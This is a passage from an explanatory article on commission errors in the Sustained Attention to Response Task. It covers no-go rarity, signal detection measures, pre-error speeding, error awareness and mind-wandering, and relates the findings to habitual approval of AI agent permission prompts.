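# Commission errors on rare no-go trials in the Sustained Attention to Response Task, and what they say about habitual approval clicks

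## What is the Sustained Attention to Response Task?

The Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART) is a four-minute computer test in which a person presses a key each time a digit appears on a screen, unless it is a particular digit, usually 3. Each digit stays up for a quarter of a second and a new one appears roughly every second, so the participant soon starts pressing in a steady rhythm. Participants very often press when the 3 appears, even though it is as easy to read as the other digits and they have known the rule from the start.

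Robertson, Manly and colleagues at a research unit in Cambridge introduced the task in *Oops!* (1997). They wanted a laboratory version of everyday slips, such as throwing away the vegetables and keeping the peelings. Psychologists have since used mistaken presses on no-go trials to study how attention fails, but they still disagree about what these errors measure.

The original design has become the standard one. The participant sees 225 digits, 25 of each from 1 to 9, in white on a black screen. Each digit lasts 250 milliseconds, and then a mask (a ring with a diagonal cross) replaces it for 900 milliseconds. At 1150 milliseconds per digit, the run takes 4.3 minutes, with no break. A three appears every ten seconds on average, but the experimenters fixed an irregular order beforehand so the participant can't predict when. The digits vary in height from 12 to 29 millimetres, so that people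 have to read the number and can't watch for a familiar shape. Before the real run, participants practise on 18 digits, two of them threes.

A trial that calls for a press is a go trial, and a trial that calls for no press is a no-go trial. The go proportion, the share of all trials that are go trials, is 200 out of 225, or 0.89. (The Cambridge papers call the 3 the "target", which can confuse a reader, since it is the one digit nobody should press for.)

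Participants are told to give speed and accuracy equal importance, but not how many milliseconds they should slow down to avoid an error. Each person has to decide this for themselves, so two people who both follow the instructions faithfully may balance speed and accuracy quite differently.

Researchers still run the task almost unchanged. Two studies from 2026 use the same 200 go trials and 25 no-go trials with the same timing. *A one-hour delayed school start improves sleep, sleepiness and inhibitory control* tested young adolescents, and *The effect of transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation on vigilance* tested people going without sleep in a military exercise. The school study describes the SART as a measure of impulsivity and sustained attention, whereas the military study treats presses on the 3 as failures of response inhibition, the ability to stop an action, and likens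 them to the decision whether to shoot.

HED Task Catalog's *Sustained Attention to Response Task*, an entry in a reference list of psychology experiments, includes variants of the task. In one, the digits 1 to 9 repeat in a fixed order, so participants can predict when the 3 will appear. Another adds thought probes, which interrupt participants to ask what they were just thinking about.

### Why the press goes to the common digit

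Older tests of sustained attention, known as vigilance tasks, work the other way round. A person watches a long stream of stimuli and responds only when a rare target appears. Robertson and colleagues thought inattentive people could do too well on these tests.

If the rule is to press only for a 3, then after a little practice seeing a 3 can trigger the press almost automatically, so someone whose mind is wandering may still score well. Scores on vigilance tasks were in fact too high, and researchers had resorted to blurring the targets or loading people's memory to bring the scores down.

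The Cambridge group fixed this by making the common digits the ones that call for the automatic response. A person who presses in rhythm without attending to the screen is then correct on 200 trials and wrong on the 25 trials being studied. To get those 25 right, the person has to actively withhold the press in time.

*The absent mind* (Manly, Robertson and colleagues, 1999) explained the difficulty of withholding a press with a theory in which familiar cues trigger routine actions automatically, and a supervisory system has to step in when the routine action would be wrong. In the SART, the screen cues a press about 46 times a minute and cues withholding fewer than six times. The task therefore constantly reinforces the habit of pressing but gives little support to the intention to withhold, which participants have to keep ready themselves.

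The 1997 paper offers some evidence on how much reversing the rule matters. It compared the SART with the Triplets test, which had the same pace, length and number of targets, but in which people pressed only when three digits in a row ran up or down (such as 5, 6, 7 or 4, 3, 2). Among uninjured volunteers, SART errors correlated with everyday absent-mindedness, as rated by the volunteers and people close to them, but Triplets scores did not. The SART also distinguished patients with brain injuries from uninjured people, which the Triplets test did not. The comparison is loose because spotting a run requires remembering the previous two digits, so the tests differ in more than which stimuli call for a press. Robertson and colleagues also conceded that the need to stop a response might account for some of their results.

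Much later, Bedi, Russell and Helton (2024) reported a cleaner test in *Perceptual decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is unlikely*. They kept the single digit 3 and changed only the rule. One group of 20 students and volunteers did the usual SART, and another group of 20 pressed only for the 3. Both groups saw each digit for only 50 milliseconds, followed by a heavier mask. The first group wrongly pressed on 38% of the threes, while the second group missed about 6% of them and almost never pressed for another digit. People were therefore more than six times as likely to get the 3 wrong when the correct response was not to press.

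So the reversal produces many errors on an easy stimulus, as Robertson and colleagues intended. Whether it does this by making people inattentive, as they believed, is a separate question.

### Commission errors and omission errors

Pressing on a no-go trial is a commission error, and failing to press on a go trial is an omission error. Commission errors arise from what psychologists call a prepotent response, which is one so well prepared that it occurs unless the person actively stops it. The term describes the state of the response at that moment without implying what caused it. A run of go trials can make pressing prepotent whether the person is watching the screen intently or daydreaming.

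Wilson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2016) report in *Go-stimuli proportion influences response strategy in a sustained attention to response task* that commission errors normally run at 30 to 50% in the SART and omission errors at 5 to 10%. With 25 no-go trials and 200 go trials, these rates amount to about 8 to 12 wrong presses and 10 to 20 missing ones. A typical participant therefore fails to press at least as often as he or she presses wrongly, but the commission error rate is higher because there are far fewer no-go trials.

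The usual range is only a rule of thumb. In the 1997 study, the uninjured comparison group averaged 4.0 commission errors on 25 no-go trials, or 16%. In *Experimental induction of state rumination*, a 2023 experiment, one group made commission errors on 51% of no-go trials in a first block and 59% in a second. An error rate from one SART study is hard to interpret without knowing who took part and under what conditions, since the proportion of go trials alone can change it substantially.

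Robertson and colleagues had 25 uninjured people take the test twice over one week. People who made many commission errors the first time tended to make many the second time, with a correlation of 0.76. That is decent reliability for such a short test, but the estimate is imprecise because the sample was small. By the usual formula, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52, which is mediocre, to 0.89, which is excellent.

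Even a carefully run session has only 25 no-go trials, so its error count is imprecise. Someone who would press on 40% of no-go trials in the long run could easily make 7 errors in one session and 13 in another by chance alone. *On the relationship between mind wandering and mindfulness* split each person's SART data into random halves and found that measures from no-go trials agreed markedly less well between the halves than measures from go trials. A single session is therefore better suited to comparing groups or conditions than to judging whether one person is unusually careless.

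### Sensitivity and response bias

The same error rate can also have different causes. Two participants might each press on 10 of the 25 threes, one because he has trouble telling the digits apart at that pace, the other because she is ready to press at anything. Signal detection theory, a standard set of tools for tasks in which people have to tell two kinds of stimulus apart, provides a separate measure for each cause.

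The theory assumes that every stimulus gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies from trial to trial, and that the observer responds whenever the evidence passes a threshold. In the SART, one can think of it as evidence for pressing. Go digits produce more of it on average than the 3 does, but the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written c, is how far the threshold sits from the midpoint between those averages.

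To get these from a participant's presses, Bedi and colleagues count a press on a go trial as a hit and a press on a no-go trial as a false alarm. Let H be the share of go trials on which the person pressed and F the share of no-go trials on which the person pressed. Then, in the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

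c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 has a z of 0, 0.84 has a z of about 1, and 0.16 has a z of about -1.

Take a participant with fairly typical results:

| | Pressed | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| 200 go trials | 192 (hits) | 8 (omission errors) |
| 25 no-go trials | 10 (commission errors) | 15 (correct) |

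Here H = 192/200 = 0.96 and F = 10/25 = 0.40. The corresponding z values are about 1.75 and −0.25, so d′ ≈ 1.75 − (−0.25) = 2.0 and c ≈ −½ (1.75 − 0.25) = −0.75.

A d′ of 0 would mean that the participant pressed for threes just as often as for everything else, so 2.0 shows a good deal of discrimination. For comparison, the average d′ in the SART groups of Bedi and colleagues was 2.70, and it was above 4 in the groups that pressed only for the 3. The negative c means that the participant leans towards pressing. A value of 0 would mean no lean either way, and a positive value a lean towards holding back. (Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula, so it pays to check which way round a given paper has it.)

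If the same person could tell the digits apart equally well but stopped leaning towards pressing (d′ still 2.0, c now 0), the formulas give presses on 84% of go trials and 16% of no-go trials. Commission errors would drop from 10 to 4, but omission errors would climb from 8 to 32, doubling the total from 18 to 36. Because there are eight go trials for every no-go trial, a participant who minds all errors equally has a good reason to lean towards pressing. This doesn't prove that real participants reason this way, but it does mean that a high rate of commission errors is not by itself a sign of someone doing the task badly.

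If a participant never errs on one kind of trial, H or F becomes 1 or 0 and z becomes infinite. A common remedy is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. In the case above, this changes d′ and c only slightly, to 1.97 and −0.74. More seriously, d′ is unaffected by response bias only if the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of stimulus. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that simple yes-or-no responses, the only kind the SART collects, cannot show whether that holds. If it doesn't, a change in readiness to press can look like a change in sensitivity. Both measures also average over the whole session, so a person who alternated between close attention and none could end up with the same d′ and c as someone who was moderately hasty throughout.

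### From digits to approvals

People who work with AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own, can face a similar situation. The agent stops to ask a person to approve an action before it runs, a request known as a permission prompt. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows one before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day and approve 97% of them. Nearly all of the requests are harmless, so approving is nearly always the right answer, and the person is there to catch the rare one that would wipe a database or send out a password. But people tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". A habitual approval click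 is one that someone gives by routine, without judging what the request contains. If it is the same kind of failure as the press on a 3, nearly thirty years of experiments on what causes and prevents that press ought to help in designing the prompts, but if the two are only superficially alike, those experiments could point designers to the wrong remedy.

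## What makes commission errors more or less frequent?

The rarity of no-go trials has the largest and best-supported effect on commission errors. Errors fall by more than half when the no-go digit, 3, appears on one trial in two instead of the usual one in nine. Time on the task, how the digits appear, age and money also matter, but the evidence on them is thinner and partly contradictory.

### Rare no-go trials

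In the third experiment of *The absent mind*, Manly and colleagues had 15 people do the SART in runs of 45 trials with short rests in between. Threes made up 11% of the trials in one condition, 22% in another and 50% in a third, and the researchers scored 50 threes in each. Participants pressed more slowly when threes were more common. The table gives the average errors and rough estimates of d′ and c calculated from those averages.

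| Share of no-go trials | Commission errors (out of 50) | Omission errors | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 16.7 | 2.6 | 2.91 | −1.03 |
| 22% | 12.9 | 1.5 | 3.29 | −0.99 |
| 50% | 6.6 | 3.0 | 3.33 | −0.55 |

The 11% and 22% conditions did not differ significantly, but the 50% condition differed clearly from both. Between the top and bottom rows, participants became much less inclined to press and slightly better at telling the digits apart. They pressed on 33% of the threes in the top row and 13% in the bottom row. If only their bias toward pressing had changed, the bottom-row rate would have been about 18%, so bias accounts for roughly three quarters of the improvement. That split is approximate because people missed so few go digits that one or two more omissions would shift the estimates of both bias and discrimination.

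Rarity also affected some people more than others. The second experiment in the same paper compared seven people who rated themselves very absent-minded in daily life with seven who rated themselves hardly absent-minded. When threes made up 11% of trials, the absent-minded group pressed on 9.4 of 30 scored threes and the other group on 3.7. When threes made up 50%, the figures were 0.4 and 0.9. Manly and colleagues concluded that frequent threes remind people of the rule, which most helps those who are bad at reminding themselves. They may be right, but when both groups make almost no errors, a difference between them is hard to detect.

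Wilson and colleagues tested rarer no-go trials. They showed students pictures of two military robots, one of which called for a press, at the usual SART pace. Each student did four runs of 208 pictures, with go proportions of 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95, and knew the proportion before each run. Among the 28 students analyzed, commission errors rose with the go proportion, and the rise was steeper at higher proportions. At 0.95, the error rate was around 70%. Each student saw only about ten no-go pictures in that run, so individual rates are very imprecise, but the trend across the group was strong.

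Wilson and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by the same group that used a simulated firearm in place of a key. Participants were supposed to shoot human actors playing foes but not those playing friends. Foes made up 11%, 50% or 89% of the people they met. Participants shot friends about equally often when foes made up 11% or 50%, but much more often when foes made up 89%. The equipment couldn't record how fast participants fired, so it is unknown whether they also sped up.

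At the other extreme, Ray and Witchel (2026), in *The Passive Strategy During a Sustained Attention to Responses Task (SART)*, tested 103 people online and included a condition in which only 4% of trials required a press. This condition had the fewest commission errors, the most omission errors and the slowest presses of any in the study.

### Is there a threshold?

Wilson and colleagues suggested that errors climb steeply once the proportion of go trials passes a threshold somewhere between 0.65 and 0.80, because the prepotent response then becomes disproportionately strong. If such a threshold exists, a commander or a designer could try to keep the proportion below it.

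But their results don't require one. The four go proportions are equally spaced, but no-go trials fall from one in two to about one in three, one in five and one in twenty. The last step is by far the largest change in rarity, so its large effect is unsurprising.

Signal detection theory makes this more exact. Suppose a participant has a d′ of 2.0 and sets his bias so as to make as few errors as possible in total, counting both kinds equally. If g is the go proportion, the best bias is

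c = −ln[g / (1 − g)] / d′

and the commission error rate F then follows from z(F) = −c − d′/2. For the four proportions that Wilson and colleagues used, this gives:

| Go proportion | c | Commission error rate | Omission error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 0.65 | −0.31 | 24% | 10% |
| 0.80 | −0.69 | 38% | 5% |
| 0.95 | −1.47 | 68% | 1% |

Commission errors rise by 8 points, then 14, then 30, although the formula contains no threshold. The rate after the last rise is close to the observed 70%, but this is partly luck, since a different d′ would have given a different rate. The same calculation fits the firearms study fairly well. With d′ still at 2.0, it gives errors on 2% of friends when foes make up 11%, 16% when they make up half and 52% when they make up 89%. A modest experiment could easily miss the first increase, which is much smaller than the second.

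The formula also predicts that omission errors fall as go trials become more common. Wilson and colleagues found no such trend, but they tested only 28 people and may have missed it. Among 406 people split across ten go proportions from 50% to 100%, omission errors did fall as go trials became more common, while commission errors rose, as a shift in bias predicts.

Bias is probably only part of the explanation. Robison (2022), in *Abrupt vs. gradual visual onsets in go/no-go sustained attention tasks*, describes an experiment by Jun and Lee that compared tasks in which 90% or 10% of the pictures required a press. People in the 90% version were more inclined to press and also worse at telling the two kinds of picture apart.

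None of this settles why people err. In *Perceptual or Motor Decoupling?*, a doctoral thesis on the SART, Bedi (2018) points out that the main rival theories all predict more errors when go trials are more common. If attention lapses cause the errors, rarer no-go trials mean longer runs of pressing, which give attention more time to drift. If people are trading accuracy for speed, rarer no-go trials mean fast pressing has fewer chances to cause an error, so people have less reason to slow down.

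### Time on task

In their third experiment, Manly and colleagues tested whether errors build up as people tire. They compared unbroken runs of 225 trials with runs of 45, keeping threes at 11% in both. Participants made 19.0 errors on 50 threes in the long runs and 16.7 in the short ones, a difference that was not significant. The researchers concluded that the interval between one three and the next affects errors far more than the total time spent on the task.

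With only 15 people, the study is weak evidence for that conclusion. Its results are consistent with anything from about one fewer error to five more out of 50 in the long runs, so working without breaks could still moderately increase errors. A run of 225 trials also lasts only a little over four minutes, and experiments with longer sessions have mostly found that errors increase.

In four experiments, Robison gave about 330 people 720 trials without a break, which takes roughly 14 minutes. Commission errors rose over the session in all four experiments. In the two that used digits, the error rate rose by about four percentage points with each block of 144 trials, or about 16 points from the first block to the last. In the two that used pictures, it rose by less than one point per block. Everyone had already spent half an hour on another reaction-time task, so they may have been tired or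 bored before they began.

Commission errors also rose from the first block to the second in *Experimental induction of state rumination*. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, they rose from 41% of no-go trials in the first of four blocks to 50% in the last in the demanding version of the task, but stayed at around 35% throughout in the easier version.

Not every study finds a decline. Hanzal, Learmonth and colleagues (2025) report in *Age differences in motivation drive performance during the sustained attention to response* that an earlier experiment of theirs found none in either young or older adults.

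When errors increase over time, people don't seem to make them because they are speeding up. Robison's participants pressed more slowly and less consistently as the session went on. They also missed more go trials and pressed on more no-go trials, which by definition means a lower d′. In the rumination study, too, errors rose while presses slowed. By contrast, when no-go trials are rarer, people make more errors and press faster. A high error rate late in a long session may therefore have a different cause from the same rate in a short session with very rare no-go trials.

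Practice doesn't seem to reduce commission errors much. In *Measuring Situational Cognitive Performance in the Wild*, people repeated a 90-second SART on their phones. They pressed on about 5.1 of 7.9 no-go trials on average, an error rate of roughly 65%. With experience they pressed slightly faster but made about as many errors.

### How the digit appears

Sudden changes on a screen attract attention, so the brief flash of each digit in the standard SART might provoke some of the presses. To test this, Robison compared digits that appeared suddenly with digits that faded in over 400 milliseconds, stayed for 400 and faded out over another 400.

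Sudden digits led to more errors than fading ones only when they also disappeared quickly. When the sudden digits lasted 300 milliseconds, participants made errors on about 59% of no-go trials, against 43% for the fading digits, and pressed about 50 milliseconds sooner. When the sudden digits stayed on screen for one second, the error rates were about 40% for sudden digits and 41% for fading ones.

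The pattern was the same with pictures. Participants pressed for city scenes and held back for countryside scenes. They made errors on about 66% of no-go trials when the pictures appeared suddenly and briefly, compared with 34% when the pictures faded in and out. When the sudden pictures stayed on screen for a second, the rates were 37% and 35%, respectively.

Robison concluded that brief digits lead people to favour speed over accuracy. In the digit experiment, people who saw the brief version pressed on go trials as reliably as the others, which is consistent with that conclusion. In the picture experiment, people who saw the brief version also missed more go trials, perhaps because a scene is harder to recognise than a digit in 300 milliseconds.

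In Bedi's experiments, cutting the display from the standard 250 milliseconds to between 50 and 70 did not increase commission errors. Too little time to see the digit is therefore unlikely to explain the errors, at least for displays shorter than the standard one. A digit that stays for a full second, by contrast, is still visible when people typically press, around 400 milliseconds after it appears. Perhaps that discourages a hasty press, but neither set of experiments tested this directly.

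### Age and motivation

Older adults usually press more slowly in the SART than young adults and make fewer commission errors. Ageing might have slowed them down, or they might care more about getting the answers right. Hanzal and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in a study of 25 students (average age 19) and 25 older adults (average age nearly 70).

Participants had to withhold their response to both 3 and 6, so no-go trials made up 20% of the total. After every 25 trials, the computer adjusted the time allowed for a response to keep each person's overall accuracy near 92%. Someone who made no errors on go trials would reach that level by making errors on 40% of no-go trials. Older participants needed no more time than the students to reach 92%. The two groups also did not differ in commission errors in an ordinary block beforehand, so the usual advantage of age didn't appear.

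The experimenters then told everyone the experiment was over, but after a break surprised them with one more block, offering £50 to whoever improved most in each age group. Both groups made fewer commission errors, and the students improved considerably more. Their d′ rose too, so they hadn't just become more reluctant to press. The evidence on whether people slowed down was mixed.

Older participants had reported more interest in the task than the students before anyone mentioned a prize, and they said the money motivated them less. Hanzal and colleagues argue that the students had been holding back effort until they were offered money. This is reasonable, but no comparison group did the extra block without a prize, so the break may account for part of the improvement. The break alone would not easily explain why the students gained more. At the least, the result is a reason not to assume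 that a student's error rate is the best he or she can do.

### How rare have no-go trials been?

No-go trials make up 11% of the standard task. Wilson and colleagues went as low as 5%, and the lowest rate in the comparison of ten go proportions was 2%, or one trial in fifty. Dangerous requests from an AI agent could be much rarer, perhaps one in a thousand.

If only one trial in a thousand is no-go, the formula for the best bias gives very different error rates depending on how easily a person can tell the two kinds of stimulus apart. Someone who considered a wrong press as bad as a missed one would press on 99% of no-go trials with a d′ of 2.0, and on 39% with a d′ of 4.0. The two errors are about equally bad when the stimuli are digits on a screen, but a wrong press is much worse when it approves a command that wipes a database.

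Testing such rates with the SART would be hard. If one in a thousand trials were a no-go, one would appear about every 19 minutes at the standard pace, and collecting the usual 25 no-go trials would take eight hours of continuous pressing. By then it would be difficult to separate the effects of rarity and fatigue.

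## What happens just before and just after an error?

People press faster in the few seconds before an error than before a no-go trial they get right. After an error they slow down, and they nearly always know they have made a mistake. These patterns help predict when an error will come, but they fit more than one explanation of why it happens.

Because participants press on almost every trial, the SART provides a continuous record of their speed. Robertson and colleagues averaged the response times for the four presses before each of the 25 threes, which span a little under five seconds. For each person, they compared response times before the threes on which the person wrongly pressed with those before the threes on which the person held back. They also averaged the response times for the four presses after each error.

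| Average response time (milliseconds) | Before holding back correctly | Before an error | After an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninjured people | 377 | 328 | 363 |
| Brain-injured patients | 381 | 345 | 349 |

Uninjured people pressed 49 milliseconds sooner before an error than before a success, and patients pressed about 36 milliseconds sooner; both differences were statistically significant. A summary table in the same paper gives a much wider gap for the uninjured group (306 against 397 milliseconds), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. When Manly and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 uninjured people, the gap was only 18 milliseconds (348 before errors and 366 before successes).

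These gaps are small compared with the ordinary variation in a person's presses. In the 1997 study, an uninjured person's response times had a standard deviation of about 68 milliseconds. With a gap of 49 milliseconds, a randomly chosen run of four presses before an error would be faster than one before a success roughly 70 to 85% of the time, depending on how closely successive presses resemble each other. With a gap of 18 milliseconds, the figure would be 57 to 65%, not much better than chance. Speeding makes an error more likely, but a short run of fast presses is a poor predictor of one.

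Robison found that errors increase over a long session while presses slow down. Participants can still speed up just before errors, because a tired participant can be slower on average than at the start and still make most errors in faster moments.

After an error, the uninjured group slowed by 35 milliseconds. They were still slightly faster than before their successes, so they seem to have returned to roughly their usual pace rather than become especially cautious. The patients also sped up before errors, but hardly slowed afterwards. Robertson and colleagues concluded that errors changed the patients' responses less. However, they report separate tests for each group, and a significant change in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

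### A much larger sample

Malykke, Siqi-Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The time course of an error*, looked for the same pattern in 17,784 players of Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players sort items by swiping each one up or down into a bin. Players began to speed up as early as 12 trials before an error and were slower for up to 15 trials after it. Before an error, a player's time on one trial was closely related to their time on the next. The error disrupted this relationship, which then gradually recovered. Matched players who made no error did not show these relationships, so the relationships probably don't appear in everyone at a certain stage of the game.

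Every item in the sorting task calls for a swipe, so an error is a swipe in the wrong direction, whereas an error in the SART is a press when there should have been none. The study therefore supports a general link between speeding and errors, but it doesn't test people's ability to withhold a response.

It gives a longer view than the SART easily can, because in the standard SART only eight go trials on average separate one 3 from the next. A window of 12 trials would usually contain an earlier 3 and perhaps an earlier error.

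With nearly 18,000 players, even a tiny change is detectable, so the speeding that starts 12 trials before an error may be slight. The average may also look smoother than what individual players did. If some sped up abruptly 12 trials before their error and others only two trials before, the average would still show a gradual acceleration.

### Drift or a deliberate pace?

Manly and colleagues offered two explanations for the speeding. One is that people deliberately search for the fastest pace they can keep without making errors. The instructions ask for both speed and accuracy, and participants can find out whether their pace is safe only when a three appears. Each time they hold back successfully, they may suspect they could go faster. When they make an error, they learn that the pace was too fast and slow down. On this view, people who make many errors may simply be reckless or inefficient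 in their search.

Manly and colleagues favoured the other explanation, that people drift into automatic pressing. As they make less effort to stay ready to hold back, they stop waiting to see which digit it is and press along with the rhythm, so their presses come sooner. An error then brings their attention back to the task, and they slow down enough to be able to stop in time.

Response times alone can't distinguish between these explanations, because both predict that people will gradually speed up, make an error and then slow down. Robertson and colleagues conceded in 1997 that people might slow down after an error because they become more cautious, not because their attention returns.

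Some slowing would also appear if the error had no effect on the person whatsoever. Imagine a participant who spends half the time in fast spells, averaging 330 milliseconds per press, and half in slow spells, averaging 390. Suppose that he presses on 55% of the threes in fast spells and 25% in slow ones. His average before an error is then

(0.55 × 330 + 0.25 × 390) / (0.55 + 0.25) ≈ 349 milliseconds

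and his average before a success is

(0.45 × 330 + 0.75 × 390) / (0.45 + 0.75) ≈ 368 milliseconds.

These are close to the 348 and 366 milliseconds that Manly and colleagues measured. If each spell lasts only until the next 3, and the spell after it is fast or slow at random, his average after an error will be 360 milliseconds. He then appears to slow down by 11 milliseconds without having reacted to the error. The result is the same whether he enters the fast spells by choice or through inattention.

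A number-judgement experiment suggests that slowing after an error isn't just a return to the usual pace. In *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness*, Kirschner, Humann and Ullsperger report that people noticed only some of their errors and slowed down only after those. The unnoticed errors were faster, at 293 milliseconds against 332, so a return to the usual pace should have shown up after them too. Noticing the error evidently matters, but both explanations require people to notice, either to correct their pace or to bring their attention back.

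Other kinds of evidence suggest drift but are not conclusive. *The P300 as a Marker of Waning Attention and Error Propensity* examined a brain response, about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, that researchers often use as a sign of how much attention the stimulus receives. The response to go trials was smaller just before an error than just before a success.

*Predicting attentional lapses using response time speed in continuous performance tasks* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2024) reviews experiments by DeBettencourt and colleagues in which a computer tracked people's speed as they worked. In one, participants used two keys to sort pictures into indoor and outdoor scenes. When their last three presses had been unusually fast, the computer showed a picture of the rarer kind. Participants later remembered these pictures less well than those shown after slow presses, even when they had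 sorted them correctly.

Inattention would explain both the brain response and the memory results, but so might a decision to hurry, since a person who hurries may give each stimulus less thought. Researchers have therefore asked people what they were thinking about just before an error, and have made them respond more slowly to see whether the errors go away.

### Do people notice their errors?

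Participants in the SART often say something like "Oops!" after a wrong press. The usual figure for how many errors they notice comes from *Impaired sustained attention and error awareness in traumatic brain injury* (McAvinue, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2005), which, according to Wilson and colleagues, found that people were aware of 99.1% of their commission errors. The standard task doesn't tell participants that a press was wrong, so they have to recognize the error from the digit, whereas someone who approves a harmful command may see nothing wrong until much later.

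McAvinue and colleagues tested 18 people with brain injuries and 16 without. The patients were less aware of their errors, so the 99.1% figure is presumably for the uninjured group. People who were more aware of their errors also sustained attention better, even after the researchers allowed for injury severity, and the same relationship appeared in a second sample of 39 people. Poor awareness could explain why the patients in the 1997 study hardly slowed down after an error, since people have to notice a mistake to respond to it.

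However, that explanation is uncertain. *Characterising error-awareness of attentional lapses and inhibitory control failures* compared 18 patients with 18 uninjured people. The patients were worse at noticing errors when the no-go digit came in a predictable sequence, but not when it came at random, as it does in the standard SART.

McAvinue and colleagues also found that both groups made fewer errors when they were told about their errors. This is puzzling if uninjured people already notice nearly all of their errors. Perhaps the feedback made participants more alert, or made them care more about getting the threes right.

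People may notice nearly all their SART errors because the task is easy. In *Examining the neural correlates of error awareness in a large fMRI study*, about 400 people did a harder go/no-go task, designed to produce unnoticed errors. They noticed 86% of their commission errors on average, but individuals ranged from 22% to 99%. In the number-judgement task, people noticed only 58% of their errors. The 99.1% figure comes from a task with one simple rule and clearly legible digits, and asking people to report their errors may have made them more watchful.

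### When do they recognise the 3?

People who know that they pressed on a 3 must have identified it either before pressing, but too late to stop, or only afterwards. Manly and colleagues thought that people detect the 3 when the press is already under way. Bedi and colleagues likewise hold that people often realise their error as they make it.

A wrong press comes perhaps 350 milliseconds after the 3 appears, about 800 milliseconds before the next digit. A participant who says "Oops!" in that interval may have recognized the error while pressing or worked it out a moment later.

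According to Murphy, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, brain recordings from a related go/no-go task show two signals after a wrong press. The first peaks at 20 to 100 milliseconds, whether or not the person notices the error. The second appears at about 300 to 500 milliseconds, and only if the person notices. The early signal suggests that the brain has often begun to register the mistake by the time of the press or very soon after, while conscious awareness probably takes longer. If the timing is similar in the SART, people would usually become aware of the error well before the next digit arrives.

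A more direct test is to ask people what they saw. In *Mind-Wandering or Task-Unrelated Thought Reports May Be a Response to Performance* (2025), participants did a fixed-order version of the task with the digits 0 to 9. For 108 of them, the final digit was a 3 instead of the expected go digit, and 86 pressed. Those 86 had been faster on the trial just before, at 263 milliseconds against 421 for those who held back. The researchers then asked everyone to type the last digit, and 73% of each group got it right.

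The people who pressed seem to have identified the 3 about as often as those who held back, though the comparison is rough because only 22 people held back. More than a quarter of those who pressed couldn't name the digit, far more than the 1% of errors that supposedly go unnoticed. Some may have forgotten it because they had to answer a question about their thoughts first.

These results count against the strongest version of the perceptual decoupling account. Perceptual decoupling is a state in which a person looks at a stimulus without registering what it is. If it caused most errors and lasted throughout the trial, people should often be unaware that they had pressed on a 3. But people could also notice the error if they were inattentive when the digit appeared, started to press, and recognised the 3 only as their attention returned. Shelat and Giesbrecht (2025) maintain in *Perceptual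 decoupling in the sustained attention to response task is likely* that decoupling does occur in the SART, although they advise researchers to stop using commission errors to measure lapses of attention.

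## Does mind-wandering cause the errors?

Mind-wandering probably causes some commission errors, but not most of them. People make more of these errors in the seconds before they report that their minds were wandering. But they also make many errors when they report concentrating, and an error can change what a person thinks about next.

According to the attention-lapse account, commission errors happen when attention lapses and people drift into pressing automatically. Many versions add perceptual decoupling, in which the 3 doesn't properly register. Wilson and colleagues point out that supporters disagree about what occupies the mind during a lapse. Some think that thoughts about other things crowd out the task, while others think that people become mindless, pressing without much conscious thought about anything.

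### Everyday slips and brain injury

If mind-wandering causes the errors, people who are absent-minded in daily life should make more of them. They seem to, but the link is weak. In the 1997 study by Robertson and colleagues, the correlation between SART errors and everyday slips was about 0.27 to 0.29, so everyday slips account for about 8% of the variation in SART errors.

A later experiment by Manly and colleagues seems to show a stronger link between everyday slips and no-go errors, partly because it left out the middle half of the volunteers. From 60 volunteers, they compared the 15 who reported the most everyday slips with the 15 who reported the fewest. The slip-prone group averaged 8.3 errors on 25 no-go trials, and the other group averaged 4.6. A correlation of 0.3 to 0.4 between slips and errors across all 60 would be enough to produce this gap.

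The two groups made similar numbers of errors when half the trials were no-go (2.0 in the slip-prone group and 1.7 in the other), but this version also split the trials into blocks of ten with rests in between. The researchers' second experiment varied only how rare the threes were, and its 14 participants came from these same two groups. It took place about two years later, so it suggests that the link is stable in those people, but it isn't evidence that the link would appear in a new sample.

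The link also doesn't show that inattention causes the errors. The questionnaire asked about slips such as throwing away the matchbox and keeping the used match, which a person might do as easily from hurrying as from daydreaming. Manly and colleagues found no significant difference in pressing speed between the two groups, which they took as evidence against haste. In the retest, however, the slip-prone people pressed 23 milliseconds sooner on average when no-go trials were rare. With seven people in each group, the true difference could be anything from about 45 milliseconds slower to about 90 milliseconds faster for the slip-prone people.

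Chen, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Effective Entropy-assisted Mindwandering Detection System with EEG Signals*, used a different questionnaire, about how aware people are of what they are doing in daily life. Men who rated themselves more aware held back more reliably, with a correlation of 0.33, but among women the correlation was −0.01. With only about 40 people of each sex, the two figures may differ by chance. Pooling them gives a correlation of roughly 0.15.

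The evidence from brain injury is also less clear than it first appeared. *Measuring sustained attention after traumatic brain injury* compared 34 survivors of moderate to severe injuries with 35 uninjured people. Those close to the patients reported clearly more everyday lapses, as expected. But the patients made only slightly and not significantly more commission errors, and errors were only weakly related to everyday slips in either group. Leaving out participants with invalid scores didn't change the results, nor did counting only each person's first attempt at the task.

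The weak correlations don't contradict the 1997 study, because a true correlation of 0.28 would reach significance in only about four in ten groups of this size. The lack of a difference between patients and uninjured people is harder to reconcile with that study. If the task measures the kind of attention that fails in everyday life, it should distinguish the two groups, as their families' reports do.

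### Asking people what they were thinking

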